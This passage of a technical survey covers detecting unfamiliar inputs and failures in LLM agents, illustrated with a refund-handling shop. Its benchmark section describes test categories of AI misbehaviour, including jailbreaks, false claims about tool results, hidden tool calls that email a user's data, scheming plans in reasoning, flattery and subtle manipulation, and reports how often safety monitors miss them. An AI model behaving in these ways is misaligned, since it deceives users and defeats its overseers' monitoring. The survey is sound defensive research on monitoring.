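Li and colleagues' objection that common detectors measure the wrong thing, which they illustrated with dogs and cats, also applies to text. They took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, and gave it sentence pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, detectors based on the model's uncertainty accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs and 92% of the QNLI pairs.

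The SNLI result may be less worrying than it looks, because SNLI uses the same task with sentences from a different source, and a model that generalises well should be confident about them. QNLI is a clearer failure because its task is different: deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Li and colleagues stress that many users would rather have a model that copes with mild shifts than one that flags them.

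Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem, because this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still arrive. Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble what arrives later. One classifier was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It recognised bottles and cans as other things but performed poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. Likewise, an agent trained to reject spam might mistake a supplier's invoice for a refund request.

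If developers have no general measure of familiarity, they can still measure coverage of something narrower, such as a list of task conditions or a log of past requests. These numbers have a clear meaning, but someone has to define the conditions or request types first.

### Covering combinations of task factors

Suppose the shop's staff describe each request by ten factors, including language, product category, method of payment and number of parcels, and give each factor five levels. There are then

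$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

possible combinations, too many to test one by one. But many software faults need only one or two conditions to occur together. For example, the agent might fail whenever a customer paid by voucher and the order arrived in several parcels. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, and each choice has 25 combinations of levels, so the number of pairs to cover is

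$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$$

Each test request has one level of every factor and therefore covers 45 pairs. If no pair were repeated, 25 requests would cover all 1,125 pairs. With ten factors, some repetition is unavoidable, but a few dozen well-chosen requests are enough.

This method can miss a failure that requires three conditions, such as a voucher, several parcels and a message in Portuguese. There are 15,000 such triples and each request covers 120 of them, so 40 requests cover at most 4,800, or 32%. One successful test of a pair also shows little about an agent whose responses vary from run to run.

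The most important assumption is that the staff chose the right factors. For example, if no factor describes quotations, the test set can reach 100% coverage without revealing that the agent fails when a customer quotes an earlier email. Ryan and McDermid's objection to human categories applies to these factors as much as to a car's operating conditions.

### Estimating the chance of a new request type

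The shop can also use its log to estimate how often it will meet a type of request it has never seen. Suppose the log contains 10,000 requests, which staff have sorted into types, and 1,200 of these types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next request is of a new type as

$$\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{requests in the log}} = \frac{1{,}200}{10{,}000} = 12\%$$

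To see why, we can remove one request at random from the log and treat it as the next to arrive. Its type would be new to the remaining 9,999 requests only if that type appeared once in the full log, which is true for 1,200 of the 10,000 requests.

The estimate assumes that future requests come from the same source as past ones, independently of each other, so it fails if the shop starts selling garden furniture or enters a new country. The same set of requests can also give very different estimates, depending on how staff define a type. If they treat every distinct wording as its own type, nearly every request is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If they use only "refund", "exchange" and "other", each type occurs many times and the estimate is zero.

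A useful definition of a request type would group requests that need the same handling. Even then, the 12% is the share of requests whose type is new to the shop's log. The model may know many of these types from its own training, and some of the types it doesn't know may be harmless. The estimate is most helpful for planning. If every request of a new type goes to a person, the staff should expect up to about 12 of them in the next 100 requests.

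### Bounding the failure rate

Instead of measuring coverage, the shop can test how often the agent fails. Suppose it completes 300 test runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%$$

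The rule of three approximates the upper bound on the failure rate as $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. If the true rate were just below the bound, a shop with 1,000 requests a day could still have nearly 10 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Someone must define what counts as a failure and be able to recognise one, but this calculation doesn't require defining types or measuring distances between texts. The runs must also be independent, and their requests must come from the same distribution as those the agent will receive in use. Three hundred steps from ten long runs would not qualify, because steps within a run are not independent. The bound no longer applies if the shop changes the model or its tools, or if fraudsters start looking for requests on which the agent fails.

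The bound applies to the average failure rate over all requests, so a rare type of request can fail much more often. If only 1% of requests involve several parcels, a random test of 300 runs will contain about three of them. Even if all three succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for that type is 63%.

The shop could instead require 300 successful runs for each of the 1,125 pairs of conditions. Since one run covers 45 pairs, this would take at least 7,500 runs. Each pair would then have its own bound of about 1%, averaged over the other conditions in the test. These bounds would still apply only to the factors the staff had thought to list.

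## Detecting unfamiliar text and unfamiliar agent runs

No detector can recognise every kind of unfamiliar text, but several scores respond to particular kinds. Developers compute these scores from a language model's probabilities, its internal activations, or its own confidence estimates. Most experiments test whether the scores help catch harmful or failed behaviour, not whether they detect unfamiliarity, so the results depend partly on how often unfamiliarity and such behaviour occur together.

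### Scores from a model's probabilities

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text $x$ of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if eight tokens were equally likely. If a developer has trained the model on the shop's past conversations, perplexity rises with foreign words, odd topics and unusual phrasing. It also rises with harmless but rare text, such as a long product code.

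A likelihood ratio removes some of this noise by comparing two models:

$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{tuned}}$ comes from a model fine-tuned on familiar text and $p_{\text{base}}$ from the same model before fine-tuning. The product code is improbable under both, so its effect largely cancels. A court summons is more probable under the base model than under a model fine-tuned on refund requests, so it scores high. In terms of Bayes' rule, the base model substitutes for the missing distribution of unfamiliar inputs.

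Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust The Typical* that this method requires a lot of computation and assumes that the base model covers every anomaly. A string of nonsense, for example, may be about equally improbable under both models, so the ratio stays low.

### Activations, ensembles and stated confidence

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The Mahalanobis distance, which TAIL-Safe applied to camera images, can also measure how far a text's activations are from those of familiar texts, relative to how much those activations usually vary. If two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 across familiar texts, a deviation of 1 counts as 10 standard deviations for the first and 0.1 for the second. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones by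 their embeddings, and reached an AUROC of 0.944 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with ordinary distance.

An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. If each model $i$ gives a score $S_i(x)$ for how unsafe a text is, one option is to use the highest:

$$S_{\text{E}}(x) = \max_i S_i(x)$$

This score rises if even one model flags the input as unfamiliar. It helps only if the models make different mistakes, and the five copies of Ahmed and Begum's robot policy mostly made the same ones.

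A developer can also prompt a model to rate its certainty from 0 to 1 and use $1 - c(x)$ as the score, where $c(x)$ is the model's rating for input $x$. This works even if the provider hides the model's probabilities and activations. But if the model gives the same rating, such as 0.95, for most inputs, no threshold can separate those inputs.

### Answer probability

When a question has a fixed set of answers, the model's probability for its preferred answer is a natural measure of confidence. If the network gives answer $j$ a raw score $z_j$, the maximum softmax probability is

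$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its answers are correct, so that, for example, 90% of the answers with a probability of 0.9 are correct. They predict correctness if right answers tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Probabilities can predict correctness without being calibrated. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and it gives every right answer a probability of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. Its average confidence is about 98%, far above its accuracy, but a threshold of 0.97 separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

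*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut et al., 2025) found a less extreme version of this pattern in 15 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probabilities were miscalibrated, but in models that did well on the questions, wrong answers had lower probabilities than right ones. The probabilities predicted correctness better in more accurate models, while calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy. Letting the models decline to answer when the probability was low improved performance, and choosing the threshold took only a small amount of labelled data.

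The study first appeared in February 2024, so its models are now old. Newer work complicates both findings. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that large models trained on human feedback are fairly well calibrated in some respects, but their calibration can worsen on easier questions, while smaller models remain badly calibrated. According to *When are likely answers right?* (2026), searching for the most probable answer often yields answers that are more probable but less often correct. A low probability can therefore be a useful warning even though choosing the most probable answer may lead to more errors.

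An agent's messages are harder to score this way than multiple-choice answers because the probability of one decision is split between different wordings, such as "We'll refund you today" and "Your refund is on its way." This may partly explain why the average improbability of an agent's wording barely predicted failure in the retail tasks Oh and colleagues used. Choosing the next tool is closer to answering a multiple-choice question because the list of tools is fixed.

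### A benchmark of failures left out of training

A guard model is a classifier trained to label conversations or actions safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models are difficult to test on new failures because developers train them on very large collections of known ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on a deliberately restricted dataset. Their benchmark is MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

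The restricted set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took the users' prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection from the AI company Anthropic, and had a language model write responses with various degrees of harmful intent. A second model judged how harmful each response was. Feng and colleagues also provided 533,620 general instruction-following examples. Monitors could use these two sets and a pretrained model, but no other safety data.

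The test data contain seven kinds of failure that the training data exclude. Four have unusual prompts:

- Jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example in a simple code.
- False claims about tools, such as telling a user that a playlist exists after the tool returned an error.
- Hidden tool calls, such as emailing a user's data to someone while answering a question about prime numbers.
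- Insecure code, written without a warning in response to an ordinary programming request.

The other three sets pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses. In the scheming set, the assistant's written reasoning describes a hidden harmful plan. In the sycophancy set, the assistant flatters users instead of telling them the truth. In the controlling set, it subtly pushes them towards harmful behaviour.

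Feng and colleagues used another language model to check whether the training data contained these failures. It usually flagged about 1% of conversations or fewer for each failure, but in one of the two training sets it flagged 7.8% for controlling responses. They attribute most of the matches to the checking model's errors.

To compare monitors fairly, Feng and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded it. With 2,160 such conversations, this allows about 22 false alarms. They combined a guard model with an OOD score as follows:

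$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to unfamiliarity. They chose the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, without using the seven new kinds. They computed perplexity with a model they trained to predict safe conversations, including the user's messages, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's activations at the last token.

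### Recall on new failures

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
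| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The guard model detected nine in ten unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on, but far fewer of most new kinds. Adding both OOD scores raised the published average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages evidently include the kinds it had trained on, because the figures can't be reproduced without them. Over the seven new kinds alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

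Detection barely improved on the three sets that matter most for agents because they involve tools or code. The best result on any of them was 14.7%, on hidden tool calls, from a model that had only general instruction training and scored conversations against written rules. But this model's published average was just 18.2%. It sometimes gave safe conversations very bad scores, so the threshold had to be extreme. When Feng and colleagues asked such models to state their uncertainty instead, three of the six they tested detected nothing at a 1% false positive rate.

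An ensemble of five guard models averaged 37.1%, slightly less than a single model, because their outputs were highly correlated. This matches the result for robot policies and suggests that different random starting points do not produce enough variety among the models in an ensemble.

Larger guard models generally did better, but in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, OOD scores helped more than size. A monitor that combined a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both scores averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. Adding both scores to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 raised its average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model with unsuitable settings. The gain also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the 9-billion-parameter monitor improved by less than two percentage points.

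### Short anomalies in long conversations

Perplexity detected sycophancy well but false claims about tools poorly. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of unusual tokens. A sycophantic response uses flattering language throughout, while a conversation with a false claim may contain only a few unusual words.

Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, and a typical token carries 2 bits of surprise, meaning the model gave it a probability of one in four. The perplexity is then $2^2 = 4$. If ten tokens carry 8 bits each, the average becomes

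$$\frac{390 \times 2 + 10 \times 8}{400} = 2.15 \text{ bits}$$

and the perplexity rises only to 4.4. Ordinary conversations probably differ from one another by more than this. If 150 tokens of flattery carry 4 bits each, the average is 2.75 bits and the perplexity is 6.7, even though no single token is as surprising as the ten in the first conversation.

A detector could instead use the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which would be 8 bits in the first example. But a rare surname or product code would also raise that score, and a lie may contain no surprising words. For example, "Your playlist has been created" is a common sentence after a tool call, but it is false if the call returned an error message. To detect the lie, a detector has to represent the relation between the sentence and the error message.

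Computing the Mahalanobis distance from the last token's activations avoids averaging over tokens, and those activations can carry information from the whole conversation. The published average for Gemma 2 9B was 44.8% with this method, compared with 39.3% when Feng and colleagues averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens.

A distance computed from activations can only detect differences that the activations preserve. In the 32B Qwen2.5 guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The distance helped most with failures far from this line. Sycophantic and controlling responses lay close to it, so they looked more familiar. Feng and colleagues think the network may have discarded distinctions irrelevant to its training, which would make some unfamiliar conversations look familiar.

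### False alarms on harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added.

They then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define familiar text for the Mahalanobis score. The false positive rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the original test sets stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging for a shop that starts to receive messages in a new language, because staff could review a few dozen flagged conversations and mark them as harmless.

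The remaining rate is more than seven times the 1% target, and the repair works only after the false alarms have begun. The result also doesn't show whether the adjusted monitor would detect harmful conversations in Swahili. The guard model's perfect score doesn't show whether it would detect them either, since a classifier that never flagged Swahili would also flag no harmless Swahili conversations.

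### Training on more kinds of failure

A developer might prefer to train the guard model on a wider range of failures and hope that it generalises to new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven failure sets to its training data. The results need careful interpretation because some sets resemble each other. For example, a guard model trained on hidden tool calls may recognise false claims about tools only because both involve tools.

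They therefore compared two arrangements. For the "union", they trained separate guard models, each with one extra failure set, and counted a conversation as detected if any model not trained on that conversation's failure type flagged it. For "all but one", they trained a single guard model on the six other failure sets together. Both arrangements can benefit from similarities between sets, so if the single model does clearly better, the variety of failures in its training data must have helped.

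| Test set | Original guard model | Union | All but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Diverse training data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but not with most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on it alone.

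The comparison may understate the benefit of variety, because each of the six models in the union has a 1% false positive rate. Together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model flags 1%. The all-but-one models also averaged 51.8% recall over the seven sets, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD scores. Some of that gain comes from similarity between the test sets, and a developer cannot count on having examples that resemble the next failure. But where more varied examples are available, collecting them looks at least as worthwhile as adding a detector. Every monitor still missed nearly all of the insecure code.

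### Modelling only acceptable text

Ganguly and colleagues go further and use no harmful examples. Their system, T3, learns what acceptable prompts look like from about 40,000 harmless ones and treats anything sufficiently different as a possible threat, so nobody has to anticipate new kinds of attack.

T3 converts each text into an embedding and looks at its neighbours. It draws a ball around each of the $m$ reference texts, just large enough to contain that text's $k$ nearest neighbours among the other reference texts. The balls are small where reference texts are plentiful and large where they are sparse. One of T3's measures counts how many of these balls contain the new text $y$:

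$$\mathrm{Density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y \in \text{ball}_i\,\right]$$

A second measure records whether $y$ lies in any ball. The other two use a ball around $y$ that contains its nearest neighbours among the other texts under test. One records whether any reference texts fall inside this ball, and the other records what share of them do. T3 repeats all four measurements with three embedding models, which gives twelve numbers per text. It then computes the final score using a simple statistical model of these numbers, fitted only to acceptable text.

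In the reported results on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, T3 flagged 2.0% of harmless texts when it caught 95% of the harmful ones. The next best system, Perspective, a commercial service for scoring toxic comments, flagged 51.7%. T3's accuracy at detecting harmful text was nearly the same across 14 languages. In a test with 5,000 prompts, checking each response every 20 tokens during generation added about 6% to the running time.

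However, the tests favour T3, because the harmful texts came from each benchmark while the harmless ones came from the same kind of collection that T3 had learned from. A detector could do well on OffensEval just by distinguishing social media posts from instructions to an assistant, even if it could not tell which posts were offensive. The test in 14 languages has the same weakness if its harmless texts were in English, since a detector that flagged all Portuguese would appear to detect harmful Portuguese perfectly. The results for Swahili in MOOD show that this is a realistic concern.

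When Ganguly and colleagues drew both kinds of text from HH-RLHF, no method did significantly better than chance. They attribute this to the data, in which the responses labelled acceptable contained a lot of profanity and often differed only slightly from the rejected ones. That is a fair explanation, but the fraudulent and honest complaints a shop receives may differ just as little. On BeaverTails and XSTest, two other safety benchmarks, T3's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.73, lower than that of most dedicated safety classifiers.

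T3 did better, with an AUROC of 0.98, against a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. This suggests that some disguised requests can be detected from their embeddings even when the wording seems harmless. Ganguly and colleagues recommend using T3 as a fast first check and a slower method that reasons about intent for borderline cases.

Two of the measures use the other texts under test, so a message's score can change with the batch it arrives in. The refund agent receives its messages one at a time, so the shop would have to choose a fixed set of comparison messages and check that the results still held.

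### Unfamiliar screens

Some agents operate a phone or computer by tapping, typing or scrolling, choosing each action based on a screenshot and the user's instruction. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect when the screenshot and instruction, taken together, are unlike the agent's training data. Uncertainty scores did poorly because the agent's outputs looked similar for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, even the best earlier method accepted between 32% and 49% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the type of device.

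GEM, short for Gaussian Embedding Modeling, uses the embedding $e$ that the agent's encoder computes from the screenshot and instruction. It finds the average embedding $\mu$ of the training data and measures how far each example lies from it:

$$d = \lVert e - \mu \rVert_2$$

These distances form clusters, so GEM fits them with a mixture of Gaussians, which is a sum of several bell curves:

$$p(d) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(d \mid \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

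Curve $j$ has centre $\mu_j$, standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and weight $\pi_j$. A standard criterion that penalises unnecessary curves determines the number of curves, $m$. GEM accepts a new input if its distance lies within $n$ standard deviations of at least one centre.

Suppose the training distances form one cluster at 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another at 16 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $n = 3$, GEM accepts distances from 7 to 13 and from 14.5 to 17.5. It flags an input at distance 13.8, which a single upper limit of 17.5 would have accepted. But GEM discards the direction of the embedding, so it also accepts an unfamiliar screen whose embedding lies at distance 10 in a direction with no training examples.

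Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL on AITZ, a set of recorded tasks from more than 70 Android apps. They treated held-out AITZ examples as familiar and eight other datasets, from phones, computers and web browsers, as unfamiliar. Their detector, GEM, classified every example correctly in five of the eight comparisons. Its lowest accuracy was 89.5%, on one set of desktop tasks. It added 6.5% to the time per step.

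These results show that GEM can tell datasets apart, which may be easier than recognising a task the agent cannot do. Desktop and phone screenshots have different shapes, and datasets can differ in resolution or in how their creators worded instructions. The choice of reference distribution also matters. When GEM used OS-Atlas, an agent trained on most of the phone datasets at an earlier stage, accuracy on phones fell to 33%. The benchmark counted these inputs as unfamiliar, although the agent had seen many of them in training.

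Wu and colleagues also tested a form of deferral in which the agent sent each flagged step to GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, and handled the rest itself. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the share of correct steps rose from 49.4% to 58.8%. They did not compare this with sending GPT-4o the same number of randomly chosen steps, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger model more often.

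### False alarms over a long run

A 1% false alarm rate is low for a single conversation but high for each step of an agent's run. Over 100 independent steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. A shop with 1,000 harmless runs of this length a day would interrupt about 630 of them. To interrupt only 5% of these runs, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per step, or one step in 1,950. Setting that threshold by conformal calibration would take at least 1,950 independent familiar steps.

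In practice the steps depend on one another, because whatever looked odd at one step usually remains in the agent's context at the next. Suppose false alarms always come in blocks of ten steps. A run of 100 steps then has ten chances for a false alarm instead of 100, and the probability of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. The average number of flagged steps is the same as if the steps were independent. If we don't know how the steps depend on each other, the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

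Calibrating on whole runs, as FAIL-Detect does for robots, accounts for this dependence directly. But it raises the threshold at each step, so a mild warning sign no longer triggers an alarm. Longer runs also have more chances to reach a high score. A threshold that flags 5% of 20-step runs might flag about 23% of 100-step runs, if each 100-step run behaved like five independent 20-step runs.

### Monitoring whole runs

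Some failures appear only over several steps, for example when an agent repeats a search with small variations and each search looks normal. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor for such cases that is trained only on healthy runs. At each step, it records features of the output, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and data about the action, such as which tool was used and whether it returned an error. A small network predicts the next step's record from the earlier ones, and the monitor uses the prediction error to measure how unexpected the step was.

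The monitor then adds up the surprise over time using CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

Here $z_t$ is the surprise at step $t$ in standard deviations above normal, and $\kappa$ is a small allowance. In a normal run, $z_t$ averages about zero and $S_t$ keeps returning to zero. If something goes slightly wrong and $z_t$ stays at 1.5, then with $\kappa = 0.5$, $S_t$ grows by 1 at each step and passes a threshold of 8 at the ninth step. A detector that raised an alarm only when $z_t$ exceeded 3 at a single step would miss the problem.

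Dubey keeps separate totals for the output, the uncertainty and the action data, and uses the largest. Averaging all the features would dilute a change in just one, as perplexity dilutes a change in a few tokens by averaging over all of them. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest total in each healthy run, so it already accounts for the many steps in a run. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step.

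Dubey collected 2,823 runs, mostly with small models such as Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and introduced faults on purpose. For each fault, the table shows the range of detection rates across the datasets that contained it.

| Fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
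| Garbled tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document returned by a search | 0–20% |

The monitor detects changes in behaviour much better than errors in content. If the courier's database returns the record for another customer's parcel and the refund agent continues smoothly, the agent's actions look normal. Dubey added features that compare each tool result with the agent's query, which raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. A wrong but plausible number still cannot be detected without another source to check it against.

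A monitor also needs time to accumulate evidence. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group, Dubey's monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of failures, because most runs ended within three steps of the first mistake. When at least nine steps remained after that mistake, it detected about half.

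The calibration also did not transfer between models. A monitor calibrated on runs of Qwen2.5 7B and used on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools, was barely better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama runs, its AUROC was 0.885. A team that replaced its agent's model would therefore need to recalibrate the monitor on healthy runs of the new model before relying on its alarms.

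Dubey compared the monitor with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that judged the runs. The judge detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It detected every change of goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted information. The monitor caught all the corrupted-information cases in the same dataset. Using both could therefore help, although the judge costs far more to run.

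Failures that arose without deliberate interference were harder to detect. Among 30 runs with unusually random outputs, 11 failed. In seven of these the agent stopped without giving an answer, and in three it invented a number. The behavioural monitors caught one of the three invented numbers. Even when Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs with the same randomness, it flagged 36% of healthy runs. A few lines of code that checked whether the last step contained an answer caught all seven runs that stopped without one.

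Simple checks also did well on a task in which the agent had to gather figures and report a total. One check recomputed the total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these data, so a later set of 120 runs is a better test. On those runs, the checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs, though the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6% at 95% confidence.

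These checks don't require an estimate of familiarity, but someone must know in advance what a correct run contains. The shop could easily check that a refund equals the price of the returned items, but checking whether the agent had understood why the customer was angry would be much harder.

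## When handing a decision to a human is worth the cost

A detector produces a score, and a separate deferral rule maps the agent's situation, including that score, to one of three choices: act, ask a human, or take a fallback action such as stopping. The shop could keep the same detector all year but use a different rule in December, when staff are busy, or for payments above 100 euros.

If the agent lacks the authority for an action, as with the 350-euro refund, a person must decide. For actions within its authority, the choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much work and delay a question would cause.

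### The basic cost rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest average cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the resulting rule in modern form. If an error costs 1 and rejecting input $x$ costs $c(x)$, the machine should reject $x$ when the probability that its most probable answer is wrong is at least $c(x)$.

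A person who takes over from the refund agent can also make mistakes, so the rule needs one more term. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent errs, $q$ the probability that the human errs, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of asking. Acting costs $pL$ on average, and asking costs $c + qL$. Asking is cheaper when

$$pL > c + qL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > q + \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an error costs 1,000 euros, a question costs 5 euros in staff time and delay, and staff err in 0.5% of cases. The agent should ask when its chance of error is above $0.5\% + 5/1000 = 1\%$. At a 3% chance of error, acting costs 30 euros on average and asking costs 10. At 0.4%, acting costs 4 euros on average, so the agent should go ahead.

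The threshold depends heavily on $L$:

| Cost of an error | $c/L$ | Ask when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 euros | 0.05% | 0.55% |
| 1,000 euros | 0.5% | 1% |
| 50 euros | 10% | 10.5% |
| 5 euros | 100% | never |

Irreversible actions need a lower threshold because $L$ is the loss that remains after any repair. Suppose the shop pays some refunds as store credit, and staff notice and cancel 95% of the mistaken ones at a cost of 20 euros each. The other 5% still cost 1,000 euros each. The average cost of an error is $0.95 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 1000 = 69$ euros, and the threshold rises to about 7.7%. For a bank transfer that nobody can recall, it stays at 1%. An agent with a 3% chance of error should therefore ask before making the transfer but not before issuing the credit.

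The threshold never falls below $q$, however large $L$ becomes. If staff make more mistakes than the agent on some type of request, asking them adds errors and cost.

The same comparison covers fallback actions. At night, calling someone might cost 40 euros, while holding the refund until morning costs 3 euros in delay and another 10 for the question itself. With a 2% chance of error, acting costs 20 euros, calling costs 45 and waiting costs 13, so the agent should wait. (The cost of a question also rises when staff receive too many of them, which a later section covers.)

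### Errors in the estimated probability

The rule requires only a rough estimate of $p$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it only matters which side of the threshold the probability falls on. If the loss for rejecting is 0.2, a system whose answer is more than 0.8 likely to be correct doesn't need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96. Making the wrong choice when $p$ is close to the threshold also does little harm. With the shop's figures, an agent that acts when $p$ is 1.2% loses only 2 euros on average compared with asking.

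Large errors in the agent's estimate of $p$ are expensive. If it estimates 0.5% when the true value is 8%, it loses 70 euros on average each time it acts. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The shop could similarly set a lower threshold for orders in several parcels if it knew that the agent was overconfident about them.

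### Learning to defer

$q$ also varies from case to case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a skin cancer detection model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A standard reject option would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Their method, learning to defer, trains the rule on the human's own decisions. For each training case $i$, let $y_i$ be the correct answer, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer and $m_i$ the human's. The variable $s_i$ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises

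$$\sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,\hat{y}_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i,m_i) + s_i\gamma\right]$$

where $\ell$ measures the loss from a wrong answer and $\gamma$ is a charge for each deferral. If the human's loss is the same in every case, this reduces to the ordinary reject option.

Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers, including one that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. This decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate than the model overall. The trained system deferred less often on younger defendants and more often on older ones. At its best, it was more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone.

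Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the rule with the fewest errors defers when the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This is the cost rule with $c = 0$ and a $q$ that depends on the case. A network cannot easily learn this rule by minimising the number of errors directly, because small changes to its weights usually leave that number unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer and train the network with

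$$-\log f_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log f_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

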